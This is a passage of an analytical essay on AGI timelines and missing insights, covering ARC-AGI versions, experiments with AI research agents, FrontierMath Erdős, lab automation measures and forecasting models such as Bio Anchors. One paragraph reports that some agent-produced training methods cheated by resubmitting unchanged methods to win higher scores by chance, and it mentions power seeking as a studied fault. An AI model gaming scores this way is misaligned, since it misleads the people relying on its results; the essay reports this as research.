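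The relevant evidence for unnamed gaps is whether closing one gap exposes another. On the first two versions of ARC-AGI, GPT-5.6 seemed to have few gaps left in July 2026, but it scored 7.8 percent on version 3. The pattern was even clearer in a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, which ARC Prize recorded in November 2026 at 96.5 percent on version 1, 81.7 percent on version 2 and 2.6 percent on version 3. These models had learned to work out rules from examples without gaining the ability to explore. Chollet had named exploration as a gap in 2025, but it would have been an unknown unknown to a forecaster who relied on the existing tests.

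So models have twice come close to solving a version and then failed on the next. Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the same will happen a third time. If it does, the chance for a fourth time is 4/5, then 5/6, and so on. Multiplying these together gives

P(at least k more gaps) = 3/(3 + k)

There is an even chance of at least three more gaps and a 25 percent chance of at least nine. At six months each, closing three would take a year and a half and closing nine would take four and a half years. The formula has the same form as Lindy's law and, like it, rests on hardly any data. ARC Prize was also looking for things AI couldn't do, which makes another gap more likely. The next one may not close in six months, particularly if closing it requires an idea like the ones Benson-Tilsen describes.

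A better sign that few gaps remain would be if people looked for them and stopped finding any. ARC Prize built the first three versions of its benchmark from problems that ordinary people can solve. For the next version, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Most people can't do that kind of work either. This may mean that short, well-defined puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI are running out. The change is much weaker evidence that few gaps remain in work that takes months and has no clear right answer, because hardly anyone has built a good test of such work.

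## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

ARC Prize has not yet built its test of open-ended innovation, but AI systems already do much of the daily work in AI research. If they also speed up the discovery of new ideas, even several missing insights could arrive soon. In the earlier example, where researchers find one insight every eight years on average, doubling that rate raises the chance of finding three within ten years from 13 to 46 percent. If AI speeds up only the engineering, the wait for ideas shortens much less.

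The overall gain depends on how much of the work still goes at the old speed:

overall speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of research time that people spend coming up with ideas, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. If ideas take half the time and the rest becomes ten times faster, research becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. Even if the rest took no time, research would only go twice as fast. But if ideas take a tenth of the time, the same tenfold speed-up makes research about 5.3 times faster.

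Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it already affects AI companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck.

The formula assumes that researchers take just as long to come up with ideas, however fast their experiments run. This is too pessimistic if they get their ideas from experimental results, because faster experiments will give them more results to think about, and too optimistic if they spend the time they save on more experiments of the same kind.

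### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions whose answers were not yet public. (An agent is a language model that can run programs and use the web on its own.) The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table have drifted beyond what a model can handle.

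Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credit for graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

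The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both sets of authors noticed that they resembled their own early ideas. The agents did worse once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small or artificial tests, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents got critical reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

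Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's software in case their own setup had held the earlier agents back. The model found a better dataset, but again made no new contribution.

These results are fairly good evidence that mid-2026 agents were bad at recovering from a failed idea. They are weaker evidence about how often agents could produce good research, because there were only two questions. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and no human researchers were given the same six days for comparison. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, they published the reviews, and the papers' flaws don't look like matters of taste. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's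 page limit.

If an AI system can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its judgements to train better research agents, much as they used human ratings to train ChatGPT. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewer was a good judge or would have rejected any paper.

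### Research with a score

Agents do much better when a computer can score their attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as making things up or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, read the other agents' results and tried again.

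The score on each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training had closed, as a share of that gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one of them unimproved. They also kept one benchmark hidden, and for all ten faults the agents' top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark too.

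Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct. Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

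Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers. Another explanation is that the starting idea hardly matters on problems like these, because most of the improvement comes from repeated testing. In support of this, 98 percent of the methods for reducing the tendency to agree with users used the same basic technique, which built on a 2023 paper. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas also didn't score higher.

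In the small test most relevant to missing ideas, two extra agents could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for agreeing with users and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, where a model takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage. Both unusual methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In a separate test with simulated conversations, one did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse.

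Agents can therefore depart from familiar approaches when someone makes them. Experienced people with eight hours to think didn't depart from them either, since their ideas scored only 36 and 41 for novelty. But a language model gave these ratings, and an unusual combination of known techniques can be rated highly without containing a new concept.

Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The same is true of a gap in AI's abilities that nobody has identified. Even when people can describe a research task, they may be unable to check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that systematic errors in such tasks can escape both the agents and the people supervising them. Adding agents would then produce more papers that seem convincing, but not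 necessarily more knowledge.

### Open problems in mathematics

A math problem can be open for decades and still have an answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. To pass, an AI system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

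*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on math problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom chose the problems from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent.

Two solutions is a better result than it may sound, because mathematicians had left these problems unsolved and each system got only one attempt at each. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. At the historical rate for conjectures on Wikipedia, a set of 68 would yield about 0.1 solutions in three months. The comparison is rough, since the Wikipedia conjectures may be harder and a new benchmark attracts attention. Not all 17 solutions should be credited to AI, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by attention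 alone, and AI is probably responsible for a good part of it.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites results such as AI's autonomous work on the unit distance problem as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can do more than carry out people's ideas. It doesn't settle whether AI can invent concepts, since a correct proof needn't contain a new concept.

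It is also unclear how far success in mathematics carries over to AI research. Learning algorithms that work in small tests can fail in large ones, so AI systems need more computing power to try thousands of them than to try thousands of proofs.

### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the resulting R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI R&D at AL4 in August,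 up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5.

The index measures who carries out the work, but a person can still supply the idea. Under Anthropic's definitions, AI identifies the problem and decides what to do about it only at AL5. All of the company's work could therefore reach AL4 while people still chose every research direction. The 26 percent figure doesn't measure speed either. If the tasks used to take 26 percent of human hours and Claude now did them instantly, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

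Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be an illusion, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

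OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. OpenAI believes it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in at least once. OpenAI doesn't report whether these people were correcting a typing error or supplying the key idea, which matters a great deal for judging whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves.

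OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is only weak evidence that AI mostly speeds up execution. A plan for a month of experiments may fit on one page, while the code for them fills hundreds, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all the planning.

Neither company's figures show how much faster research has become overall. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he found that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research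 significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Kwa and Anthropic could both be right, since a researcher who gets twice as much done may still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. But AI may write longer code than people do, which would make Kwa's estimate too high.

Surveying an AI company's staff wouldn't settle whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR warns that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

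### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A modest speed-up could still grow if better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists model this loop. Two of them, summarising the paper in a note for METR (2026), list many things that could stall an acceleration, including shortages of data or computing power and the possibility that AI improves at research without improving at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress.

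The technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same model but is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and sees OpenAI's data as a sign that the loop is weak.

A simplified version of the model shows what his estimate would mean. Suppose every improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement g times as large. The total is then

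1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the process sustains itself. If Naam is right, g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds only 11 to 25 percent to whatever progress there would have been without it.

Naam's conclusion is compatible with that of the economists, because they describe their own parameter estimates as very loose. A five- to tenfold error in the least certain link would be enough to change the answer. Naam also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

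Even a strong loop might not produce a missing insight. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggests that agents will do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as finding better prompts for a model. The initial training of large models is harder for them because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long, expensive run. Improvements there may need deep human thought. If human-level AI depends on such an improvement, agents could quickly use up the ideas that are cheap to test and then slow down. A forecaster who had extended the trend from the fast period would be too optimistic.

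### Telling a new idea from a faster search

None of the experiments in AI research has clearly produced a new concept. The agents carried out known methods quickly and searched well when they had a score to improve. The mathematical results go further, though it is too early to know whether they contain ideas that people will build on. So for now, AI will probably speed up progress mainly on gaps that already have a reliable test.

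The distinction between new ideas and faster search matters less if the missing insight is a new combination of old parts. The transformer was partly such a combination. Attention, its central component, lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of a text, and researchers had already added it to older networks that processed text one step at a time. "Attention Is All You Need" showed that a network could work without that step-by-step processing. An agent that tried enough combinations at a large enough scale might have found this design without a deep understanding of language.

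An AI system would provide more convincing evidence if it proposed a learning method whose advantage over existing methods grew with compute, as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs seems to have done. The developers would have to publish the agents' full records so that others could check that no person had supplied the idea. They would also have to report every failed attempt, because one success in ten attempts implies a much higher rate of discovery than one in a million.

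Developers could run a version of this test without waiting for the next big idea. They could train a model only on text written before 2017, give its agents the computing power researchers had then, and ask them to improve on the LSTM. If the agents repeatedly arrived at the transformer or something as good, they would have found an idea as big as the ones Scott Alexander's forecast is about. The hard part would be keeping later text out of the training data, since a single blog post explaining the transformer could give the answer away.

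## How forecasting models allow for unknown gaps

Nobody has shown that AI systems can find an idea as big as the transformer, so a forecaster who suspects that ideas are missing must still use judgement to allow for them. Some forecasters set aside part of their probability for the possibility that an idea is missing. Others move the predicted date later, or multiply their probability by the chance that somebody finds the idea. The choice can move a forecast by decades.

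### The compute that Bio Anchors asks for

For her 2020 forecast, Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take, using that year's algorithms, to train a transformative model, meaning one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute.

Nobody had built such a model, so she based the compute requirement on six quantities connected with biology, the "anchors". The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs by the age of 32, and the evolution anchor from the 10^41 FLOP of all animal nervous systems. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume an ordinary neural network that performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. For these three,

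training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, are the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. She was less sure of this than of anything else in the model. With 10^16 FLOP per second and 10^14 examples, half-minute examples require 3 × 10^31 FLOP, eight-hour examples 3 × 10^34 and year-long examples 3 × 10^37. These round numbers come close to her own medians:

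| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
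| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

To estimate how much compute would be affordable, Cotra assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a million-fold. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. For each year, she calculated the chance that affordable compute would meet each anchor's requirement, then averaged these chances using the anchors' weights.

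According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, this gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052. The results depended heavily on her settings. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists her estimates for 2036 as 2 percent with conservative settings, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with aggressive settings.

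### Ten percent for everything else

Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs that make an impossibly expensive training run feasible. The halving times in the table describe steady progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened that halving time because researchers had been working directly on narrow tasks with clear scores, and they can't work as directly on the cost of a transformative model before one exists. The model doesn't include a date or probability for any particular breakthrough, and under every anchor it limits the compute saved by better algorithms to at most 100,000-fold this century.

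Cotra's allowance for a missing insight is mostly in the last row. She considered that gradient descent might be unable to find a transformative model, even if some setting of the parameters would produce one, because training would always get stuck in bad settings. She also considered that her numbers might be too small. Altogether, she gave a 10 percent chance that the requirement was larger than the evolution anchor predicted. She thought 25 percent was defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 percent.

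She argued that the evolution anchor already allowed for almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. That would be enough to train a model more than 100 million times as large as 2020's models, on far more data than existing trends implied. Experts who are pessimistic about machine learning rarely have a training run of that size in mind, so their pessimism is weak evidence that it would fail. This is a good argument against assuming that a method that fails at ordinary scale would fail at any scale, but it has little bearing on whether an affordable training run needs a new idea.

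For the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, and called this somewhat conservative. If the other weights shrink in proportion, raising this row's weight from 10 to 25 percent lowers the chance of transformative AI before 2100 from 78 to 65 percent and moves the median to roughly the early 2060s. Raising it to 50 percent lowers the chance to about 43 percent, so the median falls after 2100.

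The forecast also depends on what the model assumes about those cases. Even if 2020 methods would never have worked, somebody could discover a better one in 2035. If half of the cases in the last row ended with such a discovery, the chance before 2100 would rise from 78 to 83 percent. Cotra knew the model left out these discoveries. She thought it gave too high a chance for the next few years, because of unforeseen obstacles, and too low a chance for distant years, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

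### Can a halving time stand in for a paradigm shift?

Yudkowsky rejected the method of dating AI from biology, and he also doubted that a steady halving time could represent a change of approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that researchers will look for methods that need less compute than the one Cotra describes, rather than just making that one more efficient, and that thirty years is long enough to find several. If AGI came in 2040, he expected it to come from a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use. If it came in 2025, he thought the method might be familiar, but Cotra's date would then be wrong.

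He tested the idea on past systems. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, a developer using only the methods of 2017 should match GPT-2 with about twice as much compute. A developer using the methods of 2006 should reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. He found neither claim believable. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubt about the language models, since even in small tests the older type of network needed up to 29 times as much compute as a transformer.

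Yudkowsky also pointed out that the median in Cotra's 2020 forecast, about 2050, was suspiciously familiar. The writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away. With so many adjustable numbers, a forecaster can unknowingly settle on a date because it seems respectable. That is a reason to distrust the median, though it doesn't show whether the date should be earlier or later.

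Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, for which Cotra wrote the report, and he concedes much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way the model describes, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could bring transformative AI much sooner. A lack of suitable training data, or tasks that AI can't learn through any amount of trial and error, could delay it for a long time.

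He uses the model to decide which forecasts would be surprising. On Cotra's figures, developers could by 2060 afford nearly any training run that anyone thinks necessary, and researchers would have had forty years to deal with the other obstacles. He therefore gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2060, though he could sympathise with anything from 25 to 75 percent. He gives it a two-thirds chance by 2100. He gives it at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, and has trouble seeing how anyone could defend more than 50 percent by then.

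Karnofsky is right that a sceptic who gives a 5 percent chance by 2060 has to explain what would delay researchers for so long when they have so much compute. But plentiful compute limits the date only if researchers find the missing ideas within a few decades of getting it, and Bio Anchors doesn't estimate how long that takes. His range for 2036 also looks too low now, because anyone whose median is around 2030 puts the chance by 2036 above his upper limit.

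### What six years did to the forecast

Scott Alexander reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox, who in 2025 had checked a later version of the model by Davidson against measurements from Epoch AI. Davidson's version added the effect of AI speeding up research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but its growth rates were similar to Cotra's:

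| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The error has a large effect because the gains compound. Alexander puts the distance to AGI in the model at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got a median of 2030.

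Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Alexander explains her error by saying that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the big savings in compute already made, while methods for the most advanced models were improving much faster. The caps in her table now look too low as well. At threefold a year from 2020, algorithmic progress would take a little over six years to reach the 1,000-fold cap for the anchor she considered most likely.

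The worst mistake in Bio Anchors therefore concerned a known unknown. Cotra had estimated it and warned readers that the estimate was weak. The mistake made the forecast too late, whereas people usually worry that unknown gaps will make a forecast too early. But the threefold rate is disputed. Estimates range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and part of the rate may come from growing compute rather than new ideas.

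AGI hasn't arrived, so Alexander compares the corrected date of 2030 with current opinion and says it "matches the current vibes". We can check the growth rates, but it is still as uncertain as it was whether about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would produce a transformative model. If an insight is missing, the corrected date will be wrong however accurate the growth rates are.

Alexander also considers Yudkowsky's objection, and by 2026 he had not seen the kind of paradigm shift he thought Yudkowsky had predicted. He counts only two sharp changes in AI's history: the growth of training runs from about 2010, which Cotra had taken into account, and the jump in time horizons around 2024 with reasoning models. He finds the 2024 change interesting but too small to undermine a model that spans so many orders of magnitude. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either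 because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody found something better. Alexander thinks the earlier dates are turning out to be right for the first reason.

That is a fair judgment of the six years, but it is a weak test of the objection, because Yudkowsky was mainly talking about what could happen over thirty years and had said that an early arrival might use familiar methods.

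In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran Cotra's Bio Anchors model with faster algorithmic progress and other changes. He let the compute requirement halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years and got a median forecast of 2036. He criticised the model for treating such rates as fixed numbers when they are uncertain and can change. If Cotra had used a range for each rate, she would have given more weight to very early dates, because an error in a growth rate compounds.

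Hobbhahn then adjusted the result by hand for what the model left out, including unknown unknowns, wars and pandemics. This moved the median from 2036 to 2041 and the tenth percentile from about 2025 to about 2028. He warned readers not to take the adjusted version's individual settings seriously, since he had chosen them to produce the overall spread he believed in. In December 2023 he wrote that his median for AGI was now 2030 or earlier. The adjustment had moved his forecast further from this later estimate, though the adjusted forecast could still prove right.

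### Ten conditions multiplied

A forecaster can also list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at a drug company, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting tournaments. They counted AI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, and companies had already deployed it at scale.

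| Condition, given the ones above it | Chance by 2043 | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
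| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for missing insights in their 60 percent estimate for algorithms. They thought nobody knew how to build AGI but that progress was promising. To judge how promising, they looked at easier problems that had taken longer than expected. The OpenWorm project had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons, whose connections scientists had fully mapped, and its simulated worms still couldn't crawl or eat. Carmakers and technology companies had repeatedly promised since 2012 that self-driving cars were a few years away. From these cases, they concluded that something was missing in the algorithms.

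Some of this evidence is weaker now that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. More importantly, the algorithms have little effect on the estimate. Even if we were certain that people would invent them by 2043, it would rise only from 0.4 to 0.67 percent. Most of the pessimism comes from the price of running AGI, the robots and the factories.

Most of the debate about missing insights defines AGI by intellectual work alone, which removes the need for the estimate about robots. Counting expensive AGI also removes the estimates for the price limit and the expansion of chip production. The remaining seven numbers multiply to about 9 percent, more than twenty times the product of all ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that AGI too expensive or too uneven to meet their standard could arrive before 2043.

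Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also raise a worry about their method, that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. The multiplication is valid if each number is the probability of that condition given that all the earlier ones have been met. Such probabilities are hard to estimate for the later conditions. By the fifth row, AGI already learns faster than people and costs less than many of them, so it could help design chip factories and power plants. The two authors say they allowed for such effects, and that AGI also makes war and regulation more likely, but nobody can check whether they allowed for enough.

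Some of the conditions also overlap. Someone estimating the chance that people will invent "the algorithms for AGI" probably imagines algorithms that learn a job in a reasonable time on affordable computers. If the 60 percent already includes some doubt about speed and cost, multiplying it by the next two rows counts that doubt twice. A success in one row can also make up for a failure in another. For example, an algorithm a thousand times as efficient as expected would make slow progress in hardware unimportant. Multiplying the probabilities accounts for this only if the forecaster bases each later one on the size of the earlier success.

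Small errors of this kind compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of the ten conditions were half as likely to fail as estimated, their probabilities would run from 58 to 97.5 percent and the product would be about 12 percent, thirty times the original answer. A forecaster can therefore be modestly too pessimistic about each condition and badly wrong about the product, though this doesn't show that 12 percent is right.

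The list has no row for conditions that nobody has thought of. Adding one with a 90 percent chance of being met would lower the overall probability from 0.40 to 0.36 percent. To account for an unknown shortcut, forecasters would have to change the existing rows or add a separate route with its own probability, and they are less likely to do either than to add a row.

### Adding time for unnamed gaps

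*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, came with a forecast of when an AI will be able to do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply than they can. Its "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with the predicted date when AI systems will match strong human engineers on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for the differences between those tasks and the real job, such as longer projects, larger bodies of code and feedback that is slow or unclear. It also adds time for gaps that aren't on the list.

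Forecasters can sometimes quantify a gap they have identified. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would start improving itself in earnest once it could do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months, and in early 2026 the best systems were approaching tasks that take people one day. Going from a working day to a working month, about twenty days, requires 4.3 doublings of this time horizon. That would take about a year and a half if the horizon doubles every four months, or two and a half years if it doubles every seven.

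An unknown gap has no trend to extend, so the forecaster has to guess how much time to add for it. Including a guess is still better than leaving it out, which amounts to guessing zero. But adding a fixed amount of time suits small gaps better than large ones. For example, a forecaster who expects the known gaps to take three years and also expects several small surprises might add six months, for a total of three and a half years.

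Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that a large idea is missing, and that finding it would take a further twenty years on average. The median stays at three years, because there is an 80 percent chance that nothing is missing, but the average wait rises to seven. There is also about a 14 percent chance that AGI hasn't arrived after ten years, which a forecaster who had only added six months would have thought impossible. Cotra's method of reserving probability works better for a single large gap and adding time works better for scattered small ones, so a forecaster who believes in both kinds needs to do both.

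### Medians that date different things

Alexander puts the range of current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates, he says, come mostly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail. If so, much of what remains of the disagreement about dates is disagreement about missing insights. The medians aren't all for the same event, however:

| Forecast | What it dates | Median |
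| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable compute for a transformative model | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | The same | 2036 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI, allowing for AI that speeds up research | 2043 |
| Hobbhahn, December 2023 | AGI | 2030 or earlier |
| Crox's update of Davidson, 2025 | AGI, allowing for AI that speeds up research | 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |

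Cotra's 2052 estimate is for when somebody could afford the training run, and Hobbhahn thought it might take up to four more years to build such a model and see its economic effects. Outperforming people at every task is also a harder standard than matching them at most jobs. These differences could explain a gap of several years between two medians, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 2030 and 2047.

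Hobbhahn and Crox both arrive at 2030, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Both started from versions of the same model and corrected the same growth rate, so if that model fails to account for a missing insight, both forecasts do too. Cotra moved her own date to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander supposes that it is now earlier.

### The catch-all hypothesis

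The last row of Cotra's table is what philosophers of science, following Abner Shimony, call the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the theories on the list is true. A scientist who divides all the probability among known theories is certain that nobody will think of a better one, which has usually been a mistake. Reserving some probability for the catch-all avoids this mistake.

Deciding how evidence should change the reserve is much harder. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. A doctor who suspects flu or measles can look up how often each causes a rash, but not how often "some disease that isn't on my list" does. That likelihood is an average over all the unlisted diseases, weighted by how probable each one is,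 so the doctor would have to list them to calculate it.

A forecaster cannot work out how likely the evidence would be under theories that nobody has invented. Suppose a forecaster gives the catch-all hypothesis a 10 percent probability, as Cotra did, and the progress that followed had a 50 percent chance under the listed hypotheses taken together. If that progress had a 5 percent chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability falls to about 1 percent. If the progress had a 50 percent chance, the catch-all stays at 10 percent, and if it had a 90 percent chance, the catch-all rises to about 17 percent. Any of these likelihoods could be right, because an unnamed obstacle might stop AI next year or might not matter until AI systems try to run a laboratory for a decade.

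When someone names a new gap, as Chollet did with exploration, the forecaster should move some probability from the catch-all for unknown gaps to the new hypothesis. But the discovery also suggests that the list of known gaps was less complete than it seemed, which is a reason to give the catch-all more probability. Cotra's remark that she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 percent is reasonable given the arguments she knew, but it is less useful for ruling out arguments that nobody has made yet.

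### Weighing a trend against missing insights

The calculation is easier with two hypotheses specific enough to have likelihoods. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to "current methods suffice" and "two insights are missing". If current methods suffice, AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If two insights are missing, and researchers find one every eight years on average, the chance is 36 percent, as in the earlier table of waiting times. The total is

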